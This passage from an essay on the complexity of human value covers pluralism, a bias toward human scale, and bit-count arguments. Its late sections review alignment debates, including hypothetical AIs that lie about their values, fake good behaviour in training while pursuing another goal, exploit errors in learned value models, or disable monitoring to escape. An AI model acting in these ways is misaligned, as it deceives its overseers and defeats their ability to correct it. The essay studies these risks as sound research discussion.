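Psychologists' shorter lists often fail that condition. Replacing "patient autonomy" with "autonomy, as it applies to patients" loses nothing, but when Schwartz's 19 values are merged into ten, a single score for universalism no longer shows that somebody cares a lot about nature and little about tolerance. The visitor to the town had a point, because a person's values can be described equally well as one or as many. But a description with fewer values isn't always as good as one with more.

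### When finer distinctions lengthen a rule

The same example can test the claim that values are complex because they are finely drawn. If the society distinguishes 16 sizes of being instead of two, there are 128 cases, since each size can occur with any of the eight combinations of the other three features.

If beings count whenever they are above a certain size, the description must specify one of 16 steps, which adds about 4 bits, for a total of about 10. If the sizes that count follow no pattern, the description needs a separate yes or no for each step, and the total is about 21 bits. In the worst case, the importance of duration, consent and publicity also changes unpredictably from one size to the next, and the description may need the whole 128-bit table.

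| Steps of size | Cases | One threshold | Irregular choice of sizes | Irregular verdict in every case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | about 6 bits | about 7 bits | 16 bits |
| 16 | 128 | about 10 bits | about 21 bits | 128 bits |
| 1,024 | 8,192 | about 16 bits | about 1,029 bits | 8,192 bits |

Going from 16 steps to 1,024 makes the distinctions of size 64 times finer. This adds only 6 bits to the rule with one threshold, because the threshold must be specified more precisely, but it adds more than 8,000 bits to the table of irregular verdicts. Finer distinctions therefore add much complexity only where verdicts vary irregularly.

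Anyone who attributes the complexity of human value to fine distinctions needs evidence that moral verdicts are irregular, and a rule can look irregular to an outsider without being so. Atari and colleagues cite research on Brahmins in India, who thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. A visitor who recorded local verdicts on haircuts would be puzzled to find ten days in which they were wrong. But the rule needs only a starting point and a length, and it belongs to a wider set of practices concerning pollution by death, which also explains the ban on meat. A reader who already knew those practices would need little extra information to learn the rule about haircuts. Verdicts that surprised even people who had grown up with the surrounding rules would be better evidence of irregularity.

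### Whether conflict makes some divisions real

A pluralist can give up on finding the correct number of values and still insist that some divisions between them are real. Values can conflict, and describing them differently doesn't remove the conflict. Schwartz placed his values on the circle largely according to which ones people find hard to pursue together, and cutting the circle into 19 pieces instead of ten doesn't bring self-direction any closer to conformity. Moral foundations theorists also defend pluralism without insisting on a number. UK Values' *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* presents pluralism as the empirical claim that morality is broad and varied, in line with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's arguments and against attempts to reduce morality to a single value such as justice or care.

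When values conflict, a description of them must also include how much each one matters, as dividing fairness into equality and proportionality shows. Suppose that Ann and Ben earn £100 together and that Ann did three quarters of the work. Equality gives her £50 and proportionality gives her £75. Someone whose only instruction is to be fair can't tell which to choose, and no further information about the work will help. They need to know how much equality matters compared with proportionality. If the two matter equally, a natural compromise is to pay Ann £62.50.

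By contrast, a hedonist's conflict between working and resting ends when the hedonist learns which option will bring more pleasure. If a conflict remains once all the facts are known, a full description of the person's values must include a priority or weight that those facts don't supply. The pluralist is right that the need for this extra information is a fact about the person.

Schwartz's results don't show how many conflicts are of this lasting kind. He was concerned with everyday decisions, in which people may not know which choice would serve some further goal. Two values can also end up on opposite sides of the circle because other people punish anyone who pursues both.

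Even a lasting conflict doesn't determine how many values there are. The rule for Ann's pay could involve two values and a weight, or it could be the definition of a single value called fairness:

Ann's share = w × £50 + (1 − w) × £75

Here w is the importance of equality, from 0 to 1. Both versions contain the same information.

Conflict also occurs within what most pluralists would call one value. Ross listed promise-keeping as a single duty, but a person may have made two promises and be able to keep only one. If considerations that rank the options in opposite orders always counted as separate values, concern for people's welfare would be billions of values, because what is best for Ann may be worst for Ben.

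The test also has no obvious stopping point. Concern for everyone's welfare and protection of nature are both parts of universalism, but they conflict over a dam that would bring electricity to a poor region and flood a forest. Protecting nature can also conflict with itself, as when a park has to cull its deer to save rare flowers. Each case may require an addition to the description, which could be a new value or a new clause in the definition of an old one.

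Conflict between values is a reason to prefer some lists to others. If a list separates self-direction from conformity, we can state an important trade-off once and apply it to many decisions, whereas if they were combined we would have to explain it outside the list. But this doesn't settle whether Schwartz should have stopped at ten values or gone on to 19, since that depends on how many of the smaller trade-offs a reader needs to know.

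Somebody can therefore have more than one value even if there is no fact about exactly how many. To show that the description of those values is long, a pluralist would have to find many priorities that a reader couldn't work out from the others, since counting entries can't show it. Someone who believes in a few finely drawn values would need the same evidence.

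## Whether human value favours one scale, and whether that makes it complex

The residents of Q Home's imaginary town cared about movement at roughly human scale. Real people may have a similar bias, and psychologists have some evidence about it. But such a bias would not necessarily make human values complex, because even a very strong preference might take only a few words to describe.

### Caring about what people could understand or influence

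In *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* (April 2025), Q Home replaced the town with the general principle that, by default, people care only about variables they could, in principle, easily understand or influence. A variable is anything about the world that can change, such as the position of a chair or the number of stones in a pile.

A variable is easy to understand, in the weak sense meant here, if it behaves simply most of the time, even if nobody knows why. Q Home's example is a green ball in somebody's field of view. The ball is easier to follow if it moves continuously, changes direction gently, moves slowly compared with other things, and doesn't have countless separate parts. A variable is easy to influence if simple actions reliably change it. Cave-dwellers could easily influence the number of stone knives made of quantum waves, just by making knives.

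Q Home gives two reasons for the principle. First, people could never have pursued something too hard to understand or influence, so it couldn't have become one of their values. Second, new values grow out of similar old ones. For example, someone might come to care about a subtle kind of fairness because it is like a simpler kind they already cared about. If so, human concern would start with the easiest variables and spread gradually to harder ones.

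Q Home applies this to a diamond. People are most likely to care about the diamond itself, the visible lump of atoms, or about images of it. They are less likely to care about its individual atoms, which are too small to handle, and less likely still to care about the photons bouncing off it, which are too fast. They are least likely to care about quantum entanglements between the diamond's atoms and those of other objects, because these behave so differently from anything in everyday life.

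Q Home thinks a chair is easier to understand and influence than a fly, which is small and fast, or the Empire State Building, which is too big to move or to observe in detail. Hunger is also easier than anger, because simple actions switch it on and off. Size and speed explain most of this ranking, so the principle would account for a bias toward the human scale. But hunger and anger have no size. If the principle is right, people favour what they can manage rather than a scale as such, though much of what they can manage is about as big and as fast as they are.

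What people can manage also depends on their tools. One commenter pointed out that pink paint looks simple only because modern society mass-produces it, and that people starting without technology would probably learn to manipulate one another's minds before they could recreate the paint industry. Q Home answered that technology has never changed fundamental values much. If it had, life without technology would seem to us to lack most of what matters, yet prehistoric people had friendship, love and adventure. Recent history supports this answer, since engineers can now move single atoms but hardly anyone values an atom's position for its own sake.

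### Friendship, novelty and taste

The LessWrong contributor TsviBT objected that many human values are about things people never fully understand. A friend is another mind who can always surprise you, and TsviBT thought this was part of the point of friendship. The desire for novelty is likewise a desire for whatever you don't yet understand.

Q Home replied that nobody can form a preference about something they can't consider, and that people who seem to care about something incomprehensible really care about some comprehensible property of it. Q Home compared a friend to a video game's pseudorandom number generator, which produces numbers with no obvious pattern. A player would find it hard to care about the exact number the generator holds at a given moment, but could easily want the game to keep the same generator. TsviBT answered that this describes short-term versions of human values,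 not the values themselves, which have to keep their meaning as a mind acquires new concepts.

The reply works fairly well for friendship, since a person can want a friend to stay alive and free without understanding how the friend thinks. But it weakens the principle. People can consider the existence of quantum entanglement about as easily as the existence of a number generator, so the principle no longer explains why they care so little about entanglement.

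David Manheim, who had argued that human values look complex because people's basic needs are met, pointed out that for thousands of years people chose the foods they liked best and improved their recipes without understanding the chemistry of food or how their brains responded to it. Q Home agreed that some judgments, such as "this song is beautiful" or "this is a conscious being", depend on brain machinery that nobody understands, and that people's feelings may be far more complex than their explicit reasoning. But caring about how food tastes is different from caring about particular chemicals, and only the second requires knowing any chemistry.

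Manheim was not persuaded, because he thought that people use the machinery to judge the options in front of them and invent reasons afterwards. They can judge foods they have tried, but can infer little from this about very different foods, so simple extrapolations would increasingly fail as the options became less familiar. Q Home then suggested counting the machinery as part of a person's ability to comprehend. Under that definition, the principle means that people can care only about things their brains can respond to. This is surely true, but brains can respond to extremely complicated patterns, so the principle would put no useful limit on how complex human values are.

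Neither objection counts against a bias toward the human scale, because friends and meals are both human-sized.

### Experiments on speed and similarity

Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (2007), in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, tested whether people see more of a mind in things that move at human speed. In their first study, 240 people rated 22 targets, including rocks, sloths, hummingbirds and humans, on how fast they move and how much they appear to have a mind. The further a target's speed was from a human's, the less mind people saw in it, with average correlations between −0.44 and −0.63 in the three groups of participants. The animals' brain weights didn't predict the ratings.

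People already have opinions about sloths, so the researchers also showed 63 students films of robots, animated shapes and action figures, played at different speeds. The students saw the most mind in the figures that moved at a human pace. Another 49 students rated pedestrians on a city street, and saw more mind in people walking at about 1.4 metres per second, the local average, than in people walking much faster or slower.

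In the last study, 94 students watched a purple blob ooze down a street and eat a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. The blob always moved at the same speed, but the people in the background moved at that speed, a third of it or about three times it. Students saw the most mind in the blob when the speeds matched, which suggests that speed relative to nearby humans matters more than absolute speed. The effect was small, explaining about 4 per cent of the variation in the ratings.

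Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014), in *Timescale Halo*, proposed that people like those who walk at a normal speed. The original street study asked only about good traits, such as intelligence and competence, so liking alone could explain its results. If a normal pace made people seem to have more of a mind, it should also make them seem better at scheming and deceiving. Hernandez and colleagues showed the original films to 96 students and added bad traits to the list. People walking at average speed scored higher on good traits, at 4.59 out of 7 against 4.24 for slow walkers and 4.12 for fast ones, but lower on bad traits, at 3.92 against 4.21 and 4.46. These results favour the liking explanation, at least for human walkers, since the study included no animals or robots.

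Liking may be the more relevant finding for what people value, because people can see a mind in something without caring about it. The two are connected, though. *Nature Relatedness as an Orientation in Moral Psychology* argues that people who see a mind in an animal tend to include it more fully in their moral concern. But none of these experiments tested whether people would give something up for a creature that moved at the right speed.

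Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019), in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, came closer to measuring concern. They showed people pairs of photographs drawn from 52 species, including humans, and analysed the choices of 2,347 European adults. They asked about half of the participants which organism's feelings they thought they could understand better, and the others which they would save if both were in danger of death.

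People were less likely to choose a species the longer ago its ancestors split from ours. For the question about understanding, scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.12 and stopped falling for species that diverged more than about 611 million years ago. For the question about saving lives, they ranged from 0.79 to 0.08 and levelled off at about 565 million years. Miralles and colleagues suggest that people respond to features they share with other species, such as a recognisable head, and that close relatives have more of them.

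Resemblance to humans is a rival to the explanation from scale. Chimpanzees are about our size and speed, but they also have hands and expressive faces, so concern for them fits both explanations. Better evidence would come from cases where the two predict different choices. A lion's mane jellyfish can grow wider than a person is tall, so someone who cared mainly about size would save it over a mouse. The study found very low scores for cnidarians, the group that includes jellyfish and corals, which suggests that most people would save the mouse.

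Size may still have some influence. People were more willing to save the oak and the great white shark than their other answers would suggest, and Miralles and colleagues note that both are large. They also mention other possible reasons for the oak, including its long life and upright shape. The tick did much worse than its relatives, but it is a parasite as well as tiny. The researchers left out microscopic organisms because our senses can't detect them, so the study could not test the bottom of the size scale.

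### Concern for insects, species and nations

Concern for insects suggests that people care about more than things near their own size. *Towards Bioethical and Functional Standards in the Slaughter Methods of Edible Insects* describes how Jain traditions extend non-violence to all living beings, whether or not anyone can show that they suffer. Concern for insects may not be rare outside such traditions. According to *Identifying trends in reporting on the ethical treatment of insects in research*, 47.2 per cent of American adults believed that insects used as livestock feed could feel pain, though someone can believe this and not mind.

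People's behaviour suggests that the bias is real but graded. *Near and Dear?* points out that most research on animal welfare concerns vertebrates, although invertebrates make up more than 95 per cent of the animal kingdom. *The developmental origins of moral concern* reports that older children are less willing than younger ones to deny a creature or thing all moral consideration. They give a little consideration to more things, although their total concern is no greater.

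People also care about things much larger than themselves, and they disagree about how large. *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (Waytz, Iyer and colleagues, 2019) reports seven studies in which liberals directed their compassion toward broader and more loosely defined groups than conservatives did. For example, liberals showed more concern for friends relative to family. If the favoured scale varies with politics, humans may not favour any single scale.

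Some of this concern for large things is concern for the people in them. A patriot who wants her country to flourish may want good lives for its 60 million people, and each of those lives is on a human scale. Concern for species is harder to explain this way. Suppose one fire kills 100 beetles of a common kind, and another kills the last 100 beetles of a rare kind. The beetles are the same size and equally unlike us, but many people would think the second fire much worse. They mind losing a lineage that has lasted perhaps a million years, which is far beyond the scale of a human life.

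The things people care about range from insects a millimetre long to the whole Earth, a span of about ten orders of magnitude. This range leaves out most of the scales that physicists study. Hardly anybody cares about a proton or the shape of a galaxy cluster for its own sake. So human value seems to favour some scales over others, but the range it favours extends far beyond things of human size.

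### Whether the bias would survive reflection

One way to test whether size matters in itself is to imagine a tiny universe that is identical to ours and contains countless people. Q Home thought of this case while trying to interpret a reader's question, and wondered whether Q Home's own measure would be biased against such a universe, implying that people are unlikely to care about it merely because it is small. The reader had meant something else, and Q Home did not pursue the case.

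Suppose that such a universe exists inside a marble, and that its people fall in love, raise children and fear death as we do. Somebody who didn't know this might drop the marble down a drain without a thought. Most people who did so would presumably be horrified to learn what it contained. Their indifference came from ignorance, so it isn't evidence that they value small people less.

Henry Sidgwick, who defended hedonism in *The Methods of Ethics*, would have agreed. He held that one individual's good matters no more than the equal good of any other from what he called the point of view of the universe. If an ant's pleasure were as great as a person's and lasted as long, it would count equally, regardless of their difference in size.

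A value with no preference for any scale could still produce behaviour that looked biased towards one. As far as anyone knows, only animals feel pleasure or pain, and animals with brains range from insects about a fifth of a millimetre long to whales of 30 metres, or about five orders of magnitude. Someone who followed Sidgwick perfectly would spend all their effort on creatures within this range and ignore atoms and galaxies except as means. An observer might conclude that this person preferred this scale, when they ignored other scales only because nothing there could feel.

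In *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (2014), the philosopher Guy Kahane argued that the size of the universe doesn't in itself make human life insignificant, though people who think about it often feel that it does. In his view, our significance depends on how much else of value there is, and empty space contains none. We may be immensely significant if Earth has the only intelligent life in the universe, but matter very little if the galaxies are full of other civilisations. We don't yet know which is true.

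Evidence from people who have thought hard about whom to help supports the same conclusion. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* compared effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can, with a control group. The effective altruists had less concern for friends and family and more for strangers and animals, including animals with little capacity to feel, but no more for plants or natural environments. Concern for beings that can feel explains this pattern better than concern for things of a certain size. The comparison doesn't show that reflection caused the difference, since people who already cared about strangers may have been more likely to become effective altruists.

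Ragusa (2025), in *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species*, says that people often feel more compassion for unfamiliar species when they learn about, for example, the intelligence of octopuses or the cooperation of bees. Learning this doesn't change the animals' size, so a preference for large animals can't be the whole reason that people cared so little before.

Some preferences for scale would probably survive. A climber who loves the Matterhorn would not accept a perfect copy one metre high in its place, however much she learned about rock. But she would lose nothing if she, the mountain and everything else shrank by the same factor, because she values the mountain being thousands of times taller than she is. The same is true of many human pleasures, such as a walk that takes all day or a house with room for friends. The scale in these values is always relative to the people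 who hold them, much as the students in the blob experiment judged the blob's speed by the pace of the people around it.

On reflection, people would probably lose most of their preference for things just because they are human-sized. They would still care about minds, which occur at only some scales, and about activities whose proportions depend on the human body.

### How many bits it takes to name a scale

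Suppose, though, that the bias is real and permanent. The shortest length in current physical theory that physicists treat as meaningful, the Planck length, is about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, and the observable universe is about 8.8 × 10²⁶ metres across. The ratio between them is about 5 × 10⁶¹, or roughly 62 orders of magnitude. Choosing one of 62 takes

log₂(62) ≈ 6 bits

Specifying a band of neighbouring orders of magnitude, such as "from a millimetre to the size of the Earth", means choosing a lower and an upper limit. There are 62 × 63 / 2 = 1,953 such bands, so specifying one takes about 11 bits. Ordinary computer text uses 8 bits per letter, so the whole preference takes less space than two letters.

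Q Home's 2022 essay concerned speed as well as size. The age of the universe is about 61 orders of magnitude longer than the Planck time, the shortest time in physics, so specifying a band of durations takes another 11 bits. A person might also care more about things of some sizes than others, as the evidence on insects suggests. Giving each of the 62 orders of magnitude in size its own weight from 0 to 9, with no pattern, takes 206 bits.

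| What the description specifies | Possibilities | Length |
|---|---|---|
| One order of magnitude of size | 62 | about 6 bits |
| A band of sizes | 1,953 | about 11 bits |
| A band of sizes and a band of durations | about 3.7 million | about 22 bits |
| A separate weight from 0 to 9 for every order of size | 10⁶² | about 206 bits |

Even the longest of these takes only 26 bytes, about the length of the phrase "people matter, atoms don't". A full specification would also have to define size and which things have it, since a friendship has no length in metres. But almost any description of the physical world would include those definitions, and preferring one size to another doesn't make them longer.

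The bias has an even shorter description if it favours things near one's own size, as it seemed to in the town's example. A reader who already knows about humans could then work out which band it favours, so K(bias | humans) may be only a few bits.

A preference for one scale can even make a description of value shorter. In an invented example, somebody might care about any of 300,000 things, of which 30,000 are at the human scale. Without a preference for scale, a description might need 300,000 bits, a yes or no for each thing. With an 11-bit instruction to ignore everything outside the human scale, it needs at most 30,011. Any rule that excludes a large class of possibilities at once shortens a description in the same way.

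In *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* (2025), Q Home suggests that a few fairly simple mathematical properties capture how easy something is to understand or influence, and that the variables people care about share a lot of structure. Otherwise, Q Home argues, our values would feel like an endless list of obscure rules that we could never remember. In the dialogue about the town, a bias toward one level was meant to explain why value is complex, but here a similar bias is a reason to expect that what people care about can't be arbitrarily complicated.

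Q Home distinguishes this kind of simplicity from Kolmogorov complexity, and something can be simple in one sense but not the other. One reader mentioned the Mandelbrot set, an infinitely detailed shape generated by a very short equation. Its Kolmogorov complexity is low, but nobody could easily follow its boundary. The positions of 10,000 pebbles scattered on a beach are easy to see and to change one at a time, but a complete record of them would be long. So values made up entirely of manageable things could still need a long description. The length would come from the number and arrangement of those things, and the preference for their scale would add almost nothing.

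### If a level includes everything found there

A defender of Q Home's original argument can reply that "level" meant all the objects and concepts found at a given scale, not a number of metres. On this reading, caring about the world at the human level means caring about doors, promises, birthdays and dogs, and explaining all of those to a reader who knows only physics would take a very long text.

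The complexity profile, developed by the physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam, makes this reply more precise. It records how much information it takes to describe a system at each scale. In one version of the profile, scale means how many parts of the system act together. Suppose that 12 soldiers each start marching with either the left or the right foot. If they choose independently, a full description takes 12 bits, but each bit describes only one soldier. If they form three squads of four, and everyone in a squad starts with the same foot, the description takes only 3 bits, and an observer who can't make out anything smaller than a squad still needs all 3. If all 12 start with the same foot, the description takes 1 bit, which is still needed at every scale up to the whole group.

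| How the soldiers march | Scale 1 | Scales 2 to 4 | Scales 5 to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 12 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| In three squads of four | 3 bits | 3 bits at each | 0 bits |
| All together | 1 bit | 1 bit at each | 1 bit at each |

The figures for the 12 scales add up to 12 in every row. Coordination makes the soldiers simpler to describe one by one, but adds structure at larger scales.

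Like the independent soldiers, a gas has an enormous amount of detail at the scale of its molecules and almost none at the scale of a room. A town has structure at many scales, because the molecules in a human body move together and people coordinate with one another. So the defender is right that levels differ in how much they contain. An instruction to care about things roughly a metre across would cover very little in a gas but a great deal in a town. The instruction is equally short in both cases, so the additional information comes from the town.

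A value can be simple even when it concerns a complex level. A finer description of the world never needs less information than a coarser one, so the profile is highest at the smallest scale. If every value were as complex as the level it concerned, preferences about atoms would be the most complex of all. But the goal of having as much diamond as possible concerns atoms, and it is one of the simplest goals anyone has proposed.

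The profile also doesn't show which objects at a level matter, only how much information the level contains. A similar problem came up when a commenter told Q Home that the idea was the Kolmogorov structure function. This function measures how well a program of limited length can narrow down an object, by finding the smallest set containing the object that such a program can generate. Q Home objected that applying it to a long video of dogs would yield programs that generate sets of similar videos, without showing which part of a program corresponds to the dogs.

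Q Home's proposed solution is a series of world-models. The first would use only the variables that are easiest to understand and influence, and each later one would add slightly harder variables and predict the world better. If each model is similar enough to the one before, someone could trace a dog from a patch of brown pixels in an early model to a physical animal in a later one. The proposal is about world-models, whether or not it would work. The task would be easier if different minds settle on similar concepts, as the natural abstraction hypothesis claims, but Q Home doesn't think the proposal depends on this.

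Let L be the full stock of objects and concepts at the human level. Then

K(V) ≤ K(L) + K(V|L) + c

This is the earlier formula for values and world-models, with L in place of W. If most of the information is in K(L), the complexity lies in a world-model, or at least in the part of one that concerns the human level. The preference for that level specifies only which part matters. So the reply makes the argument from scale much more plausible, but it also turns the argument into a version of the view that the complexity lies in beliefs.

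To defend the preference for one scale as a separate view, someone would have to show that it makes K(V|L) small, so that a person who knew all the human-level concepts and the favoured level would need to learn almost nothing else to know what humans value. This seems unlikely. An agent could know all about doors, promises, birthdays and dogs and still want only as many chairs as possible. Chairs are the right size and are easy to understand and influence, but nobody would call the agent's values human. If L contains 30,000 concepts, marking which ones matter could take up to 30,000 bits, compared with 11 for naming the band. A pattern among the marks might shorten the description, but it would have to come from something other than scale, because all the concepts belong to the same level.

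A set of concepts may also give no guidance about options outside it. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants according to the ants' own concepts. In one scenario the humans may take only actions that ants could recognise. When a fungus strikes, they can lead infected ants away from a colony, but they can't develop a medicine, and many colonies collapse. In another scenario the humans may do anything except alter the ant hill, and they fill other planets with laboratories to protect the ants on Earth. Conitzer asks whether the ants might have liked to spread to other planets too, even if this meant living in slightly different hills. A complete list of things at the ants' level would include food, predators and hills, but it wouldn't be enough to work out how much change to a hill is worth accepting for a new planet.

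## Whether the location of the complexity changes how hard value is to specify

Yudkowsky put forward the complexity thesis to warn against giving a powerful AI a short goal. A million-bit goal is too long to write by hand, whether it describes a hundred values or one. But the most capable AI systems now learn mostly from text and feedback, and nobody writes out their goals. For these systems, the source of the complexity could matter a great deal, because it affects which examples they need and how much of what they must learn is already in their world-models.

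### Whether anyone could safely commit to a simple goal

The reader who brought up diamonds in the Arbital comments thought people couldn't safely commit to one specification of even such a simple goal. The only possible exception they could think of was the view that the future should be as complex as possible.

To specify diamond as a value, people would have to decide whether a stone with a few nitrogen atoms counts, and whether a tonne of diamond today is worth two tonnes in a billion years. They would also have to define carbon in a way that survived new discoveries in physics. The answers might add only a few hundred bits to the specification, but if one of them was wrong, nobody could change it afterwards.

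If value became simple on reflection, that would help AI builders less than some people hope. Suppose that hedonism is true and fits on one page. Builders who weren't certain of that page would be unwise to fix it permanently in an AI, so they would still need an AI that accepted corrections, just as they would if value were complex.

The reply in the thread was that complexity still matters for smaller tasks. If people had simple, reliable ways to tell good outcomes from catastrophic ones in everyday jobs, and were unsure only about humanity's distant future, they could build an AI for those jobs and leave the larger question open. But it may be hard even to make an AI pause safely when somebody presses a button. The instruction "stop when someone presses this" does not settle whether the AI may keep people away from the button.

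Another way to ask less of an AI is to focus on what it refuses to do. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that much of the safety we get from an AI's motives will come from a tendency to reject rogue actions, rather than from caring about the same long-term outcomes as we do. This tendency need not resemble human virtue, as long as it produces safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the AI meets. If this is right, builders can leave out most of Frankena's list. They still have to convey what counts as rogue, which isn't trivial. Switching off a monitoring program can be routine maintenance or an escape attempt, depending on whether the people in charge asked for it.

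### How closely a learned description has to match

The warning about short goals also relies on fragility, the claim that a small error in the description loses most of the value. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, questioned this claim in *But exactly how complex and fragile* (2019). She pointed out that in the usual illustrations, someone writes a description by hand and leaves out something enormous, such as consciousness. She compared this to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A program that learns from photographs also makes mistakes, but its faces usually look like faces. Grace expected a learned description of human flourishing to have similarly mild errors. She could even imagine a handwritten description coming close if a hundred people worked on it for a hundred years.

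A commenter answered that any maximizer would find "bugs" in its model of human morality and exploit them. Whether this is a serious problem depends on how large the model's worst errors are. Suppose that a model scores every possible future from 0 to 100 and is never wrong by more than 3 points. An AI that chooses the future with the highest score can then lose at most 6 points compared with the best one. The chosen future may be worth 3 points less than its score, and the model may have scored the best future 3 points too low. In general, if U is the true worth of a future and the model's error is never more than ε, then

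U(best) − U(chosen) ≤ 2ε

This holds however hard the AI searches. But people who test a learned model usually see its typical errors and not its worst ones. Suppose instead that the model is exactly right about every future except one in 10,000. It gives those exceptions 100 points although they are worthless, and gives no other future more than 99. Somebody who checked 300 futures at random would have only a 3 per cent chance of noticing anything wrong. The AI's chance of finding one of the exceptions, and choosing it, rises with the number of futures it considers:

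| Futures considered | Chance of choosing a worthless one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% |

Image recognition gives some reason to take the second case seriously. When researchers adjust an image to make part of a recognition network respond as strongly as possible, they tend to get meaningless noise if they add no other constraint. A program that draws typical faces stays close to the photographs it learned from, but a search for the most face-like image can end up far from any of them. So the comparison with faces supports Grace's view for an AI that sticks to familiar kinds of future, but not for one that searches very widely.

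The commenter thought bugs would exist because morality is "complex and fragile", but fragility is the point in dispute, and it doesn't follow from complexity.

Arbital gives a better reason to expect bad errors in a learned description. The examples may not contain every distinction that matters. If they leave 50 of the 1,000 bytes undetermined, up to 2^400 specifications, or about 10^120, fit the examples equally well. Some of those may match our judgments about everything that has happened so far but not about futures nobody has seen.

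Grace thought that much also depends on how quickly AI gains influence. If an AI takes over the world suddenly, its values stay as they are. If AI systems gain influence gradually, people can keep modifying them, and the outcome depends on whether the corrections keep up. She noted that corporations, political processes and most individuals already have aims that differ somewhat from broad human values, and that laws and social pressure restrain them. She thought nobody had shown that imperfect AI systems would be harder to restrain. The commenter who raised the problem of bugs agreed that the possibility of correction matters a great deal to the question.

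### Language models that answer moral questions

Four years later, people could ask a learned system about human values. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 was evidence against part of the older worry. He was criticizing Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had long worked on how to give an AI good goals.

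Barnett's claim concerned what they called value identification, the problem of producing an explicit function that separates valuable outcomes from worthless ones. He didn't accuse them of thinking that an advanced AI would fail to understand people. An AI that merely understands human values may lie about them or keep quiet, so its builders can't use what it knows. GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally does what people mean instead of what they literally said. Barnett expected that builders would soon be able to describe an outcome to a similar model and use its verdict as an adequate value function, by which he meant one about as good as an ordinary person's judgment.

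Barnett defended this standard with one of Yudkowsky's own essays, about a man who wishes for his mother to be far from a burning building and gets his wish in a way that kills her. Yudkowsky wrote that a finite message could describe all the judgments a person would make, but that it needn't be small. Barnett took this to mean that the information was already in an ordinary brain, and that the problem was getting it into the wish. He also cited a talk in which Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares had called this a fairly realistic picture of AI, because Mickey's instruction left out other things he cared about. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at such a task.

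All of this is compatible with human values being complex. GPT-4 learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and a program that consults it can be short because the complexity is in the model. Barnett concluded that the complexity of value shows only that an AI must learn human values, since nobody can write them out by hand. He thought this ruled out extremely naive approaches but was little evidence about whether alignment, meaning getting an AI to pursue the right goals, was hard.

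MIRI had said something similar itself in a 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes. The complexity thesis never ruled out a system learning what humans value. The agenda says that nobody could directly program a rule for recognising cats in pictures, but that somebody could specify a system that learns to recognise them, and that the same might be true of human intentions.

Arbital had, however, advised suspicion of an AI that seemed to produce correct moral answers from nowhere, because it was more likely to be saying whatever would make its programmers trust it than to have found a simple core of ethics. A language model learns from text in which people constantly discuss right and wrong, so its moral answers don't come from nowhere. The advice therefore applies less to the model's knowledge than to its motives, which were the subject of the main reply to Barnett.

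### Knowing what people value and caring about it

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what humans would approve of. He thought the hard part was instilling preferences in the AI, and that complexity mattered because it increased how much had to be instilled. An intricate pattern would be harder and riskier to instill than a single bit. He compared the help from better predictions to the help smoother ball bearings would give someone building a perpetual motion machine. Barnett answered that he had never denied the distinction between predicting approval and instilling preferences, and that Yudkowsky was arguing against a claim Barnett hadn't made.

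Another participant summed up Barnett's position as the claim that a very short program can now point to roughly human values by asking GPT what is good. Somebody objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is just as short. In the notation of conditional complexity, K(value | humans) was small long before language models existed, and that didn't solve the problem. Others in the thread pointed out that a person on the telephone is slow and doesn't know the details of the AI's decision, whereas a language model can be part of the AI and work from the same information. It can also give feedback millions of times during training.

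Feedback of this kind matters only if it affects what the AI wants. Bensinger argued that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad preferences. A reasoning defect that makes an AI worse at economics will probably make it worse at astrophysics too, so training for almost any skill helps to remove it. But an AI that cares nothing for human welfare can be just as good at astrophysics. The commenter 1a3orn replied that training bites back against whatever its designers penalise. If half the training examples concern doing the right thing, a system that behaves badly will score as poorly as one that gets its facts wrong.

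Bensinger responded by imagining an AI that comes to want digits of pi when its builders want it to maximise diamond. If it also believes that making diamonds is the best way to get more digits in the long run, perhaps because its programmers want diamonds, it will behave perfectly in training, so no penalty will distinguish it from the AI they intended. 1a3orn thought this too abstract, because builders control the training and can make the feedback steadily more detailed. For example, an AI that had learned never to lie would lose points until it also learned that one may lie to Nazis. More detailed feedback helps to correct an AI's idea of what people want, but it can't expose the AI that wants digits of pi, because that AI already gives the right answer to every question.

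The thread also contains a more exact account of why a good world-model may not be enough. A better world-model shortens the description of every goal, including the bad ones, so the important quantity is how complex the intended goal is compared with its rivals. Suppose that training tends to produce simple goals, and that each extra bit halves the odds. If G is the intended goal, B is a bad goal that fits the training equally well, and W is the AI's world-model, then

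odds of G against B = 2^(K(B|W) − K(G|W))

Suppose a crude world-model needs 10,000 bits to describe G and 9,900 to describe B, and a much better one needs 200 and 100. The better model makes the description of the good goal 50 times shorter, but if each extra bit halves a goal's probability, the odds still favor B by 2^100 to 1. These figures are invented, and nobody knows how closely real training follows this rule. But the example shows that a small K(V|W) can make value easy to specify without making it a likely result of training.

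Yudkowsky added that he wouldn't want to put a model of human moral talk in charge of the galaxy anyway. He would want an AI to value things like low impact or accepting correction, and he thought these values were missing from the training text because humans don't have them. Someone replied that people write about these concepts, so a language model can learn them. Both can be right, since a model can learn a concept from people who discuss it but don't hold it as a value.

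### What happens when training rewards something narrow

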